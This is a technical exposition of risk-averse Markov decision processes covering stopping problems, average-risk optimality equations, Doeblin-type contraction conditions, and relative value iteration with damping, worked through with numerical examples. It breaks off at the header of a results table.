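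Optimal stopping, where the only decision is when to end the process, shows how risk aversion changes a policy. In an example that Çavuş and Ruszczyński adapt from Karlin, a seller receives independent random offers Y, pays c to wait for another, and can always accept the best offer so far. A risk-neutral seller accepts any offer of at least x, where x solves E[(Y − x)₊] = c. With a coherent risk measure, the rule has the same form, but the smallest expectation over the risk envelope replaces E in this equation. If the envelope contains the original distribution, the threshold is no higher than the risk-neutral one.

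Suppose offers are uniform between 0 and 100 and waiting costs 2. The risk-neutral threshold is 80. CVaR at level 0.1 removes the best tenth of offers and lowers the threshold to 71. CVaR at level 0.5 lowers it to about 36, so a more risk-averse seller accepts an offer sooner.

### The transplant example and randomised policies

Çavuş and Ruszczyński also consider a patient who can wait or have an organ transplant, using invented transition probabilities. Each month of waiting yields one month of life and carries a 0.118 per cent risk of death. A transplant carries an immediate 9.218 per cent risk of death. Life after a successful transplant lasts 610.46 months on average, and its risk-adjusted value, using mean-semideviation at λ = 1, is 515.35 months.

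A risk-neutral patient should wait, since waiting forever gives an average of 847 months against 554 for an immediate transplant. With mean-semideviation, the transplant is narrowly the best deterministic choice, with a risk-adjusted value of 424.7 months against 424.0 for waiting.

A randomised policy does better than either deterministic policy. Çavuş and Ruszczyński find that the optimal policy each month is to wait with probability 0.9873 and have the transplant with probability 0.0127, which gives a risk-adjusted value of about 427.6 months. They explain that randomising dilutes the immediate risk of death over a long random wait.

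The gain depends on applying the risk measure to the choice of action as well as the next state. Mean-semideviation penalises outcomes that are worse than the mean. Death falls short of a mean of 468 months when the transplant is assessed alone, but of only about 429 months in the mixture, so the same 9.218 per cent risk carries a smaller penalty.

Randomizing loses its advantage in the model of Shen and colleagues, which averages the separate risks of the actions. An average cannot be better than its best component, so a deterministic choice is always optimal. Here that choice is the transplant, at 424.7 months.

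The separate assessment seems more appropriate for a patient. Once the random draw has selected the transplant, the patient faces the same risk of death as if they had chosen it. The transplant is then worth 424.7 months, less than the 427.6 months from drawing again, so the patient would prefer to repeat the draw.

Some measures make randomisation useless even when they cover the choice of action. Çavuş and Ruszczyński prove this for measures of the form

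min over ξ of E[ξ + G(X − ξ)],

where G is convex and non-decreasing, G(0) = 0, and 1 is a subgradient of G at zero, meaning that G(z) ≥ z for every z. The class includes CVaR, mean-CVaR and the entropic measure. A mixture of actions must use one ξ for all of them, whereas separate assessment can choose the best ξ for each. The risk of the mixture is therefore at least the average of the separate risks, and some single action does at least as well. Mean-semideviation is outside this class, which leaves room for the gain in the transplant example.

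## Long-run average cost: when the operator contracts

A queue or a power grid has no goal state where costs stop, so its total undiscounted cost usually grows without limit. The long-run average criterion suits such problems. Under some policies the nested risk per step does not converge, so Shen and colleagues use its limit superior, the highest level it keeps returning to.

The exit chain becomes such a problem if the process can return from the cost-free state 0 to state 1. We keep the exit probability at 0.1 and set the return probability to 0.2. This return chain could describe a machine that is under repair in state 1 and working in state 0. CVaR at level 0.05 raises the weight on staying in state 1 from 0.9 to 0.947 and the weight on returning to it from 0.2 to 0.211. Value iteration from zero, with γ = 1, gives the following values.

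| Iterations n | v(1) | v(0) | v(1) − v(0) | v(1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 4.59 | 1.62 | 2.97 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 8.72 | 5.10 | 3.62 | 0.872 |
| 20 | 16.76 | 12.97 | 3.79 | 0.838 |
| 50 | 40.76 | 36.96 | 3.80 | 0.815 |

Both values grow without bound, so the iterates do not converge in the sup norm. Their difference settles at 3.8, after which each iteration adds 0.8 to both.

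### The average-risk optimality equation

The two limits solve the average-risk optimality equation,

g + h(x) = min over a of { c(x,a) + R(h|x,a) }.

The constant g is the long-run risk per step, and the relative value h(x) measures how much worse it is to start in x than in some other state. In the return chain, g = 0.8, h(1) = 3.8 and h(0) = 0. For state 0, the right-hand side is 0.211 × 3.8 = 0.8, which equals g + h(0). For state 1, it is 1 + 0.947 × 3.8 = 4.6, which equals g + h(1). With the expectation in place of CVaR, g would be 0.667.

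With γ = 1, the equation is Th = h + g, where T is the risk-aware Bellman operator. Th and h differ only by a constant, so the span of Th − h is zero, even though h is not a fixed point of T unless g is zero. The span seminorm is therefore the natural measure of convergence. It also shows convergence sooner than the running average does. The difference in the table is within 0.01 of its limit after 20 iterations, while v(1)/n is still 0.015 too high after 50.

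The equation can have a solution even when the differences never converge. Take two states that always swap, with costs of 1 and 0. Then g is 0.5 and the relative values differ by 0.5, but value iteration started from zero gives (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on, so the difference between the two states' values alternates between 1 and 0. The differences do converge if T shrinks spans.

### The Doeblin-type condition

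For a finite MDP, the condition of Shen and colleagues requires a constant κ between 0 and 1 and a single risk measure ν, applied to functions of the state, such that R(v|x,a) − κν(v) is monotone in v for every state and action. Equivalently, whenever v ≥ w,

R(v|x,a) − R(w|x,a) ≥ κ( ν(v) − ν(w) ).

An increase in v must raise the risk of every state-action pair by at least κ times the increase in ν, and ν must be the same for every pair.

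When the risk map is the expectation, ν is the expectation under some distribution μ, and the condition becomes P(y|x,a) ≥ κμ(y). A share κ of the next-state distribution is then the same for every state and action, as if the process restarted from μ with probability κ. Wolfgang Doeblin used this condition for Markov chains in the 1930s. For a coherent measure, it is enough that every distribution q in every risk envelope satisfies q(y) ≥ κμ(y), which prevents the opponent from removing the common part.

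The measure ν need not be an expectation. For the return chain with CVaR at level 0.05, a suitable choice is

ν(v) = max{ 0.8v(1) + 0.2v(0), 0.6v(1) + 0.4v(0) }, with κ = 0.263.

If v(1) is larger, κν gives weight 0.211 to state 1 and 0.053 to state 0. From either starting state, CVaR gives at least 0.211 to state 1 and at least 0.053 to state 0, so no weight in R − κν is negative. A similar calculation covers the case where v(0) is larger.

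### The contraction

The proof turns the average-cost operator into a discounted one. Subtract κν from the risk map and rescale what is left:

R̃(v|x,a) = ( R(v|x,a) − κν(v) ) / (1 − κ).

The condition makes R̃ monotone. Adding a constant k to v adds k − κk to the numerator and therefore k to R̃, so R̃ is also translation invariant. It is zero at zero, which makes it a monetary risk map and hence non-expansive in the sup norm. Rewriting T in terms of R̃ gives

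(Tv)(x) = κν(v) + (Sv)(x), where (Sv)(x) = min over a of { c(x,a) + (1 − κ)R̃(v|x,a) }.

The operator S has the form of a discounted risk-aware Bellman operator with discount factor 1 − κ, so the proof for discounted costs shows that ‖Sv − Sw‖ ≤ (1 − κ)‖v − w‖.

The remaining term, κν(v), has the same value in every state. It cancels when we compare one state with another, so Tv − Tw and Sv − Sw have the same span. Now choose the constant k for which ‖v − w − k‖ is half the span of v − w. Replacing w by w + k shifts Sw by the constant (1 − κ)k, which leaves the span unchanged. Since a span is at most twice the sup norm,

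span(Tv − Tw) ≤ 2‖Sv − S(w + k)‖ ≤ 2(1 − κ)‖v − w − k‖ = (1 − κ) span(v − w).

T is therefore a contraction with modulus 1 − κ in the span seminorm. For the return chain, the modulus is 0.737, which is also the actual rate at which the difference in the table approaches 3.8. An error in that difference shrinks by a factor of 1,000 in 23 iterations.

Shen and colleagues use the same rescaled map but compare the risks of two states directly, which lets them treat unbounded costs as well.

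### Existence of h and uniqueness of g

Shen and colleagues obtain h by treating functions that differ by a constant as one function. The span is a true norm on these classes, and Banach's theorem applies. On a finite MDP the operator S gives h directly. As a contraction in the sup norm, it has a fixed point h, and then

Th = κν(h) + Sh = κν(h) + h,

so h solves the optimality equation with g = κν(h). In the return chain ν(h) = 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04, and 0.263 × 3.04 is 0.8.

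Any two solutions have the same g. If (g, h) and (g′, h′) both solve the equation, n applications of T turn h into h + ng and h′ into h′ + ng′. T is non-expansive in the sup norm, so these functions differ by at most ‖h − h′‖ for every n, which is impossible unless g = g′. Neither this argument nor the proof that g is the optimal average uses the Doeblin-type condition. As in the discounted case, monotonicity shows that Ng + h(x) is at most the nested risk, under any policy, of N steps followed by a terminal cost h. Dividing by N and letting N tend to infinity removes the effect of h, so no policy has an average risk below g, and the minimising actions give a stationary deterministic policy that attains g from every state.

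The condition also makes h unique up to a constant, since the span of the difference between two solutions would otherwise have to shrink under T and stay the same. From any starting function, the iterates approach h geometrically in span. Relative value iteration uses this convergence to keep its numbers bounded.

Shen and colleagues also construct a risk-aware counterpart of the stationary distribution. For a fixed policy with cost c, it is a risk measure m that satisfies m(c + R(v)) = m(v) + g for every v. In the return chain, m(v) = 0.8v(1) + 0.2v(0) whenever v(1) is at least v(0). The weight 0.8 is the long-run share of time in state 1 under the pessimistic probabilities. The weights are different when v(0) is larger, whereas a stationary distribution has fixed weights.

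### Why unichain is not enough

Risk-neutral theory often assumes that an MDP is unichain, meaning that every stationary policy gives a chain with one recurrent class (a set of states that the process keeps revisiting) and possibly some transient states, which it eventually leaves for good. The original exit chain, in which state 0 is absorbing, is unichain. Its expected average cost is 0 from both states.

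Under CVaR at any level α ≥ p, the envelope includes a transition law that keeps the process in state 1 with certainty. The n-step risk is n from state 1 and 0 from state 0, so the average risks are 1 and 0, respectively. No pair (g, h) solves the optimality equation. At state 0, the equation is g + h(0) = h(0), so g = 0. At state 1, it then becomes h(1) = 1 + max{h(1), h(0)}, which is impossible.

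If α is below p, the equation has a solution with g = 0 and h(1) = (1 − α)/(p − α), the total risk found earlier for the undiscounted problem.

Wang and Delage describe the Doeblin-type condition as stronger than unichain and note that unichain alone does not make average risk independent of the starting state. The exit chain shows why. The unichain assumption concerns the recurrent classes under the true probabilities, but the average risk depends on the recurrent classes that the opponent can create, and in this chain the opponent turns state 1 into a second recurrent class.

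### Which risk measures qualify

Wang and Delage prove the Doeblin-type condition for several families of measures, assuming that in the true chain some state z has positive probability of being the next state from every state-action pair. Their theorem also assumes that every stationary policy gives an irreducible chain, one in which every state can reach every other, but their proof of the condition uses only the assumption about z.

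One family is the spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles of the cost with a weight function φ that integrates to 1. If φ is at least ε > 0 everywhere, the measure equals ε times the expectation plus a monotone remainder, so raising v(z) by 1 raises the risk by at least εP(z|x,a). The condition then holds with ν(v) = v(z) and κ equal to ε times the smallest value of P(z|x,a), provided κ is below 1. For mean-CVaR, ε is the weight η on the mean.

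The theorem also covers utility-based shortfall measures whose loss function has slopes between ε and L, and the factor is then ε/L. For an expectile with τ of at least 0.5, this equals (1 − τ)/τ. For optimised certainty equivalents, which have the form min over ξ of E[ξ + G(X − ξ)], the factor is the smallest slope of G. Wang and Delage extend both results to loss functions that are convex for gains and concave for losses, or the reverse, so the decision maker need not be risk-averse everywhere.

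Pure CVaR falls outside the theorem. Its weight function is zero below level α, and the corresponding G is flat for negative values. But it can still satisfy the condition. Suppose z has probability above α from every state-action pair. CVaR can raise the total probability of all other next states to at most (1 − P(z|x,a))/(1 − α), so z keeps at least the remainder, which is (P(z|x,a) − α)/(1 − α). The condition therefore holds with ν(v) = v(z) and

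κ = (p_z − α)/(1 − α),

where p_z is the smallest probability of z from any state-action pair. If a service system empties with probability at least 0.3 at each step, whatever its state, CVaR at level 0.2 has κ = 0.125.

We can compare these guarantees with the actual rates on the exit chain with p = 0.1. Here z is state 0, with smallest probability 0.1. In any model, every next state keeps at least the share of its true probability given in the second column.

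| Measure | Guaranteed share | κ | Guaranteed modulus | Actual modulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean-CVaR, η = 0.5, α = 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean-semideviation, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.945 |
| Expectile, τ = 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.947 | 0.947 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 or more | 0 | none | none | 1 |

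The formula is exact for CVaR here. It gives the correct modulus for α below 0.1, and κ reaches zero precisely where the average risk begins to depend on the starting state.

CVaR can also satisfy the condition when no state has probability above α from every state-action pair. In the return chain at level 0.5, state 1 has probability 0.9 from itself but only 0.2 from state 0, and state 0 has probability 0.8 from itself but only 0.1 from state 1. T is still a contraction because both states are always possible. CVaR divides the probability of the highest-valued state by 1 − α, up to a maximum of 1, so we can take ν to be the worst case, the largest value of v over all states. If every state has probability at least p_min from every state-action pair, the condition holds with κ = p_min/(1 − α), or with any κ below 1 if that ratio is 1 or more. For the return chain at level 0.5, κ is 0.2 and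 the modulus is 0.8.

Even with this contraction, the answer can be uninformative. In the return chain, g is 1 at every level from 0.1 upwards, which is the value it would have if nobody ever repaired the machine.

Wang and Delage state that the entropic measure satisfies the condition, citing a proposition of Shen and colleagues. That proposition assumes P(y|x,a) ≥ κ₀μ(y) and, for β = 1, obtains κ = κ₀exp(−2M), where M bounds the size of the smaller function w. This constant shrinks as the functions grow, so the proposition does not give a single κ that works for all of them. The exit chain is a counterexample to Shen and colleagues' argument that bounded functions are enough when costs are bounded. It satisfies the assumption with κ₀ = 0.1, but with β = 0.5 its average entropic risk is 1 + log(0.9)/0.5, or about 0.79, from state 1 and 0 from state 0, so the span of the iterates grows without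 bound, by about 0.79 per step.

If every next state is always possible, the entropic measure satisfies the condition with a single κ. We can take ν to be the entropic measure under a fixed distribution μ. For the return chain, if μ gives state 1 probability 0.6 and state 0 probability 0.4, κ = 1/6 works at every β.

### Unbounded costs

A queue with no upper limit can take arbitrarily long to return to any given state, so no κ may work for all states at once. Shen and colleagues then require the Doeblin-type condition only on a central set of states and add a Lyapunov condition, which pulls the process back towards that set. For a coherent measure, this condition requires a non-negative function W, such as the squared queue length, with

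R(W|x,a) ≤ mW(x) + K

for some m < 1 and K ≥ 0. The central set contains the states where W is at most some B > 2K/(1 − m). Because the bound involves R, the pull must survive the opponent's choice of distribution.

The distance here is the largest value of |v(x) − v(y)|/(w(x) + w(y)) over pairs of states, with w = 1 + bW for a small positive b. If W(x) + W(y) is at most B, both states lie in the central set and the argument with ν applies. Otherwise the Lyapunov condition shrinks the ratio. The two cases together give a contraction, so g and h exist as before.

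The paper's example is a system whose next state is b(a)x plus standard normal noise, where the action a sets b(a) and |b(a)| ≤ ε < 1. The risk measure is the mean-semideviation with exponent 2 and λ < 1. With W(x) = x², the risk of W at the next state is at most ε²x² + 1 + λ√(2 + 4ε²x²). For ε = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, this bound is about 91 at x = 10, below the current W of 100, so the process moves inwards. At x = 1 the bound is about 3, above the current W of 1, and the constant K absorbs the difference. The Doeblin-type condition holds on any bounded set of states because some worst-case distribution always has a density at least 1 − λ times the true density.

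For the entropic measure, the Lyapunov condition applies to its coherent upper bound, the worst case, as the drift bound did for discounted costs. The worst case of an unbounded W is infinite under normal noise, so the theory covers only bounded costs. Shen, Obermayer and Stannat (2015), in *On Average Risk-sensitive Markov Control Processes*, remove this restriction. They first limit the growth of the costs and the risk map so that all iterates stay in a set of functions with bounded weighted span. The upper bound then has to hold only on that set, where it can be finite.

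For the entropic measure, the conditions reduce to three, and value iteration converges geometrically when they hold. First, some weight function W₁ must satisfy the Lyapunov condition under the entropic measure itself. Second, costs may grow no faster than W₁ raised to some power below 1. Third, on each set where W₁ is bounded, the next-state distributions must lie between two positive multiples of a common measure.

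### Existence under weaker assumptions

The average risk can be independent of the starting state even when no κ exists. Suppose that every stationary policy gives an irreducible chain under the true probabilities, and that every risk envelope contains the true distribution. The opponent can then leave the probabilities unchanged until the process reaches the worst starting state, and distort them from there. The expected time to reach that state is finite, so it doesn't affect the long-run average, and no starting state is better than another.

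Discounted values turn this idea into a proof. Let V_γ be the optimal nested risk with discount factor γ, and let costs lie between 0 and C. Let D be the longest expected time to travel from one state to another under any stationary deterministic policy and the true probabilities, and let y be the state where V_γ is largest. From any other state x, the opponent can keep the true probabilities until the process reaches y, after a random number of steps t. Ignoring the costs on the way, which are non-negative,

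V_γ(x) ≥ E[γᵗ]V_γ(y) ≥ V_γ(y) − (1 − γ)E[t]V_γ(y) ≥ V_γ(y) − CD.

The second inequality uses γᵗ ≥ 1 − (1 − γ)t, and the last uses V_γ(y) ≤ C/(1 − γ). The span of V_γ is therefore at most CD, however close γ is to 1. We can write V_γ as its value at one fixed state plus a remainder h_γ. The remainders stay bounded, so they converge to a function h along some sequence of discount factors approaching 1. The product of (1 − γ) and the value at the fixed state converges to a number g along a further subsequence, and the discounted Bellman equation becomes the average-risk optimality equation.

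Wang and Si (2025) prove in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* that the equation has a solution if and only if a span of this kind is bounded. They study robust MDPs with finitely many states and actions, which cover every coherent risk map. Instead of irreducibility under the true probabilities, they need only the weaker condition that, for each stationary policy, the opponent can choose transition probabilities, possibly depending on the policy, under which every state reaches every other. An irreducible true chain meets this condition, so CVaR at any level gives a constant average risk in such models.

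They also consider unichain models. The equation has a solution if the uncertainty sets are compact and every stationary policy gives a Markov chain with a single recurrent class under every choice of probabilities in those sets. The exit chain meets this requirement for α below p. For larger α, the envelope contains a distribution that makes both states absorbing.

A solution obtained in these ways does not guarantee that value iteration converges. Let state 1 cost 2 and lead to state 2 with probability 0.9 and to state 3 with probability 0.1. States 2 and 3 cost nothing, state 3 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads to state 1. The true chain is irreducible, and it is also aperiodic because returns to state 1 can take two or three steps. Under the expectation the differences converge and g is 0.952. CVaR at any level of at least 0.1 can ignore the slower route through state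 3, which leaves a cycle of exactly two steps. The iterates from zero are then

(2, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0), (4, 2, 2), (4, 4, 2), (6, 4, 4), …

The average risk is 1 from every state, but v(1) − v(2) alternates between 2 and 0 forever. Updating v to the average of v and Tv removes the oscillation, because averaged iterations of a non-expansive map converge in finite dimensions whenever the map has a fixed point. T has a fixed point up to an additive constant.

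For the entropic measure, Wang and Delage cite a 1999 result of Cavazos-Cadena and Fernández-Gaucherand that replaces the Doeblin-type condition with the requirement that the chain be irreducible and aperiodic under every stationary policy.

### Contraction in robust average-reward problems

Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, assume more than Wang and Si to obtain a rate. They evaluate one fixed policy and require its chain to be irreducible and aperiodic under every kernel (full set of transition probabilities) in a compact uncertainty set. They then derive a one-step contraction in the span seminorm and use it to show that on the order of 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the policy's value function and average reward to accuracy ε.

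The one-step contraction does not hold in general, even for a single known kernel. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to states 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each. This chain is irreducible and aperiodic. If two functions differ by 0 in states 1 and 3 and by 1 in state 2, then after one step they differ by 1 in state 1 and by 0 in state 2, so the span of their difference is still 1. After three steps, the span of the difference between any two functions has shrunk by at least half. A corrected result for a whole uncertainty set must therefore bound several steps together and cover sequences of different kernels, since the opponent may switch kernels between steps.

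The Doeblin-type condition gives another way to show a one-step contraction for two of the three types of uncertainty set that Xu and colleagues study. A contamination set contains all mixtures (1 − δ)P + δq, where q is any distribution over the states. For costs, the worst-case expectation is (1 − δ)E[v] + δ max v. Subtracting δ max v leaves (1 − δ)E[v], which is monotone in v, so the condition holds with κ = δ and ν equal to the worst case over all states. T is then a contraction with modulus 1 − δ for any true chain. A total variation set, in which the opponent may move up to δ of the probability anywhere, has the same modulus because the worst state always ends up with at least δ. This argument does not settle Wasserstein sets, where the limit on moving probability depends on distance, so the opponent may prefer a nearby state to the worst one.

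The following table compares the assumptions for finite models with coherent risk maps or compact uncertainty sets.

| Assumption | Optimality equation | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Doeblin-type condition | g unique, h unique up to a constant | converges geometrically in span |
| True chain irreducible under every stationary policy, true distribution in every envelope | g unique | may oscillate |
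| Unichain under every stationary policy and every kernel in the set | g unique | may oscillate |
| Irreducible and aperiodic under every kernel, for one fixed policy | g unique, h unique up to a constant | span may fail to shrink in a single step |

Contamination and total variation sets let the opponent send the process to the worst state from any state, whereas risk envelopes exclude transitions that are impossible under the true probabilities. In the exit chain, a contamination set with δ = 0.1 lets the opponent return the process from state 0 to state 1, and the worst-case average becomes 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, from either starting state. CVaR at level 0.1 does not allow this return, so the averages remain 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 0.

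## Relative value iteration with a risk map

With long-run average cost, the values in plain value iteration grow by about g per step, and eventually a computer can't store them precisely enough. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits. In a machine-replacement problem below, the risk is 68.75 per step, so the values pass 17 million after 250,000 iterations. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 2 apart, so the program can't represent a difference of 1 between the values of two states, although such differences determine the policy. Wang and Delage describe the problem as overflow.

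Relative value iteration cures it by subtracting a constant from all values at every step. White introduced the method for expected costs in 1963, and Wang and Delage extended it to general risk maps. If Vₙ denotes the n-th relative iterate, the algorithm is

Vₙ₊₁(x) = (TVₙ)(x) − f(Vₙ),

where T is the risk-aware Bellman operator with γ = 1 and f turns a function on the states into a single number. Wang and Delage impose two conditions on f:

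- It shifts with constants: f(0) = 0, and f(v + k) = f(v) + k for every constant k.
- It is Lipschitz: |f(v) − f(w)| ≤ L‖v − w‖ for some constant L.

The simplest choice is the value of one reference state, f(v) = v(x₀). The average, smallest and largest values over all states also qualify, as does any monetary risk measure of v under a fixed distribution on the states. All of these have L = 1. The function f need not be monotone. For example, f(v) = 2v(1) − v(2) meets both conditions with L = 3.

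Because of the shift condition, the algorithm removes any error that is equal in all states. Suppose that V* is a fixed point of the algorithm, so that f(V*) = g, and that the current iterate is V* + k. Applying T gives V* + g + k, and subtracting f(V* + k) = g + k leaves exactly V*. If f were instead the sum of two states' values, the algorithm would subtract g + 2k, and the error would alternate between k and −k forever. *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration* (Yu, Wan and Sutton, 2025) introduces monotonicity conditions that allow a wider range of functions f in a related learning algorithm with expected rewards.

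A common variant subtracts f(TVₙ), computed from the new values, instead of f(Vₙ). If f is the value at a reference state, that value then stays at zero and the subtracted amount tends to g. Wang and Delage use f(Vₙ) because it suits learning from samples better.

### The convergence proof

The proof compares the relative iterates Vₙ with the plain iterates vₙ₊₁ = Tvₙ, starting both from the same function. They differ only by a number:

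Vₙ = vₙ − f(vₙ₋₁) for every n ≥ 1.

For n = 1, this is the definition of the algorithm. If it holds for some n, it also holds for n + 1, because both T and f shift with constants:

Vₙ₊₁ = T(vₙ − f(vₙ₋₁)) − f(vₙ − f(vₙ₋₁)) = vₙ₊₁ − f(vₙ₋₁) − f(vₙ) + f(vₙ₋₁) = vₙ₊₁ − f(vₙ).

Subtracting constants therefore never changes the differences between states or the minimising actions.

The next step shows that successive plain iterates differ by almost exactly g. Let h solve the average-risk optimality equation, and choose a constant k for which ‖vₙ − h − k‖ is half the span of vₙ − h. Since T(h + k) = h + k + g and T is non-expansive, vₙ₊₁ is within half that span of h + k + g. Adding the two errors gives

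‖vₙ₊₁ − vₙ − g‖ ≤ span(vₙ − h) ≤ (1 − κ)ⁿ span(v₀ − h).

The last inequality is the span contraction, which follows from the Doeblin-type condition.

The change from one relative iterate to the next is

Vₙ₊₁ − Vₙ = (vₙ₊₁ − vₙ − g) − (f(vₙ) − f(vₙ₋₁ + g)).

By the Lipschitz condition, the second bracket is at most L‖vₙ − vₙ₋₁ − g‖, so both brackets shrink to zero. Wang and Delage conclude at this point that the iterates converge. The conclusion holds because the bound above is geometric, so the sum of all remaining changes also tends to zero. Shrinking changes alone would not be enough, since the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grow without limit.

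The limit V* satisfies V* = TV* − f(V*), which is the optimality equation with h = V* and g = f(V*). This equation determines h only up to a constant. If V* + r were also a limit for some constant r, then f(V* + r) = g + r would also be the long-run risk, which is unique, so r = 0. The choice of f therefore determines which solution is the limit, whatever the starting function.

Comparing Vₙ directly with V* in the same way also gives a rate:

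‖Vₙ₊₁ − V*‖ ≤ ½(1 + L) span(Vₙ − V*).

With a reference state, L = 1, so the error after n + 1 steps is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ times the initial span.

### Values for state-action pairs

The algorithm can also store one number for each state-action pair. Q(x,a) is then the relative risk of taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards:

Qₙ₊₁(x,a) = c(x,a) + R(min over a′ of Qₙ(·,a′) | x,a) − f(Qₙ).

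Here f can be the value of one pair, the smallest value in one state or the average over all pairs. This version needs more memory, but once it has converged, the best action in a state is the one with the smallest Q. Choosing that action requires no transition probabilities, which is why Q-learning algorithms build on this form.

Wang and Delage first prove convergence for state-action pairs. They treat each pair as a state of a process without decisions and move the minimisation over a′ into the risk map. The combined map is still monetary, but it is usually not convex, even if R is, because a minimum is concave. The proof still applies because it does not require coherence, only the monetary axioms and the Doeblin-type condition, which the combined map inherits from R. Taking the minimum over actions then gives the theorem for states.

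### A two-state example

Suppose state 1 costs 1 per step and state 2 costs nothing. The process stays in state 1 with probability 0.6 and in state 2 with probability 0.7. CVaR at level 0.2 divides the probability of the worse next state by 0.8. This raises the weight on state 1 from 0.6 to 0.75 when the process is in state 1, and from 0.3 to 0.375 when it is in state 2. With f(V) = V(2), the algorithm is

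V(1) ← 1 + 0.75V(1) + 0.25V(2) − V(2)

V(2) ← 0.375V(1) + 0.625V(2) − V(2)

Both right-hand sides use the old values. Starting from zero, plain and relative value iteration give the following results.

| Iterations | Plain values | Relative values | Gap between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (1.75, 0.375) | (1.75, 0.375) | 1.375 |
| 3 | (2.406, 0.891) | (2.031, 0.516) | 1.516 |
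| 4 | (3.027, 1.459) | (2.137, 0.568) | 1.568 |
| 5 | (3.635, 2.047) | (2.176, 0.588) | 1.588 |
| 10 | (6.640, 5.040) | (2.200, 0.600) | 1.600 |
| Limit | none | (2.2, 0.6) | 1.6 |

The long-run risk is g = V(2) = 0.6, compared with 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.429 under the expectation. Each step multiplies the error in the gap by 0.375, the difference between the weights 0.75 and 0.375. Under the expectation, the factor is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial value takes eight iterations with CVaR and six with the expectation.

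A relative step can increase the sup-norm distance between two functions. The functions (0, 0) and (1, −1) are 1 apart, but one step turns them into (1, 0) and (2.5, 0.75), which are 1.5 apart. The span of their difference falls from 2 to 0.75. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) notes that the relative map for expected rewards is also non-expansive only in the span seminorm.

The iterates also provide a stopping rule. If every entry of TV − V lies between two numbers, so does g, because each application of T, starting from V, adds at least the smaller number and at most the larger one. *Universal Complexity Bounds Based on Value Iteration for Stochastic Mean Payoff Games* (2022) states this bracket for relative value iteration in games. After five iterations of the example, the bracket places g between 0.5956 and 0.6030. The running average v(2)/n of plain value iteration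 takes 96 iterations to come within 0.01 of g. The bracket also bounds the loss from stopping early, since the policy that attains the minimum in TV has an average risk no greater than the upper end.

### Periodic chains and damping

Subtracting constants does not help when the differences between states oscillate. Consider again the two states that always swap, with costs of 1 and 0. The next state is certain, so every monetary risk measure assigns it its own value and TV = (1 + V(2), V(1)). With f(V) = V(1), the relative iterates from zero are

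(1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 0), …

The correct value is g = 0.5, with a gap of 0.5 between the states. With f(V) = V(2), the iterates alternate between (1, 0) and (1, 1). No other f makes them converge, because f does not affect the gap. The bracket for g stays at 0 to 1, so the stopping rule is never satisfied.

The Doeblin-type condition excludes this chain. State 1 always leads to state 2, so raising v(1) by 1 does not change the risk in state 1 and cannot raise the common measure ν. The same argument applies to v(2). Raising both values by 1, one after the other, therefore cannot raise ν, but translation invariance requires ν to rise by 1, so no such ν exists.

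A standard repair is damping, also called Krasnoselskii–Mann iteration, which moves only part of the way to the new values:

V ← θV + (1 − θ)(TV − f(V)), with θ between 0 and 1.

With θ = 0.5 and f(V) = V(1), the swapping chain reaches (0.5, 0) after one step and stays there, with both g and the gap correct. Akian and Naepels (2023), in *Solving irreducible stochastic mean-payoff games and entropy games by relative Krasnoselskii-Mann iteration*, show that averaging T with the identity leaves h unchanged and multiplies g by 1 − θ. They also show that relative value iteration with the averaged operator converges if and only if the optimality equation has a solution. Their theorem assumes only that T is monotone and that adding a constant to V adds the same constant to T(V), so it covers every monetary risk map on a finite MDP.

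Damping thus makes value iteration converge in models where the optimality equation has a solution but undamped iteration may oscillate, such as the three-state chain that CVaR reduces to a two-step cycle. With θ = 0.5 and starting values of zero, the gap between the values of states 1 and 2 in that chain is 1 from the first step on, and the gap between states 2 and 3 approaches 1 at rate 0.5. Damping does not produce convergence in the exit chain with CVaR at level p or higher, because the optimality equation then has no solution.

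For the expectation, damping is equivalent to making the chain lazy, so that it stays in its current state with probability θ and otherwise moves as before, with costs multiplied by 1 − θ. With a risk map, damping and laziness can give different results. If we make the swapping chain lazy with θ = 0.5 and then apply CVaR at level 0.5, the opponent can keep the process in state 1 forever, and the average risk, after undoing the scaling of costs, is 1 instead of 0.5. The averaging must therefore be done outside the risk map.

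Damping slows convergence on chains that would converge without it. In the two-state example with CVaR, θ = 0.5 changes the rate from 0.375 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.375, or about 0.69, so reducing the error to a thousandth of its initial value takes 19 iterations instead of 8.

### Machines, reservoirs and inventories

Wang and Delage used relative value iteration to compute optimal policies for three standard problems:

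- **Machine replacement:** A machine has 30 levels of wear. Operating and maintenance costs rise with wear, replacement costs 301.5, and a failure costs twice as much.
- **Reservoir management:** The operator of a reservoir with levels from 0 to 19 releases up to 5 units of water per period to meet a demand of 4. A shortage costs 15 per unit, an overflow 20 per unit and each released unit 2.
- **Inventory:** A shop holds up to 9 items and faces a random demand of up to 9. Each item costs 5 to order and 1 to hold, and each unit of unmet demand costs 10.

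The comparison covers four risk measures: the expectile with τ = 0.9, an optimised certainty equivalent with slopes 2 and 0.5, mean-CVaR with η = 0.1 and α = 0.2, and the expectation. The certainty equivalent is the same as mean-CVaR with η = 0.5 and α = 2/3. The left half of the table gives each policy's average risk under the measure for which it is optimal, and the right half compares all four policies under the expectile.

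| Policy optimal for | Machine, own measure | Reservoir, own measure | Inventory, own measure | Machine, expectile | Reservoir, expectile | Inventory, expectile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
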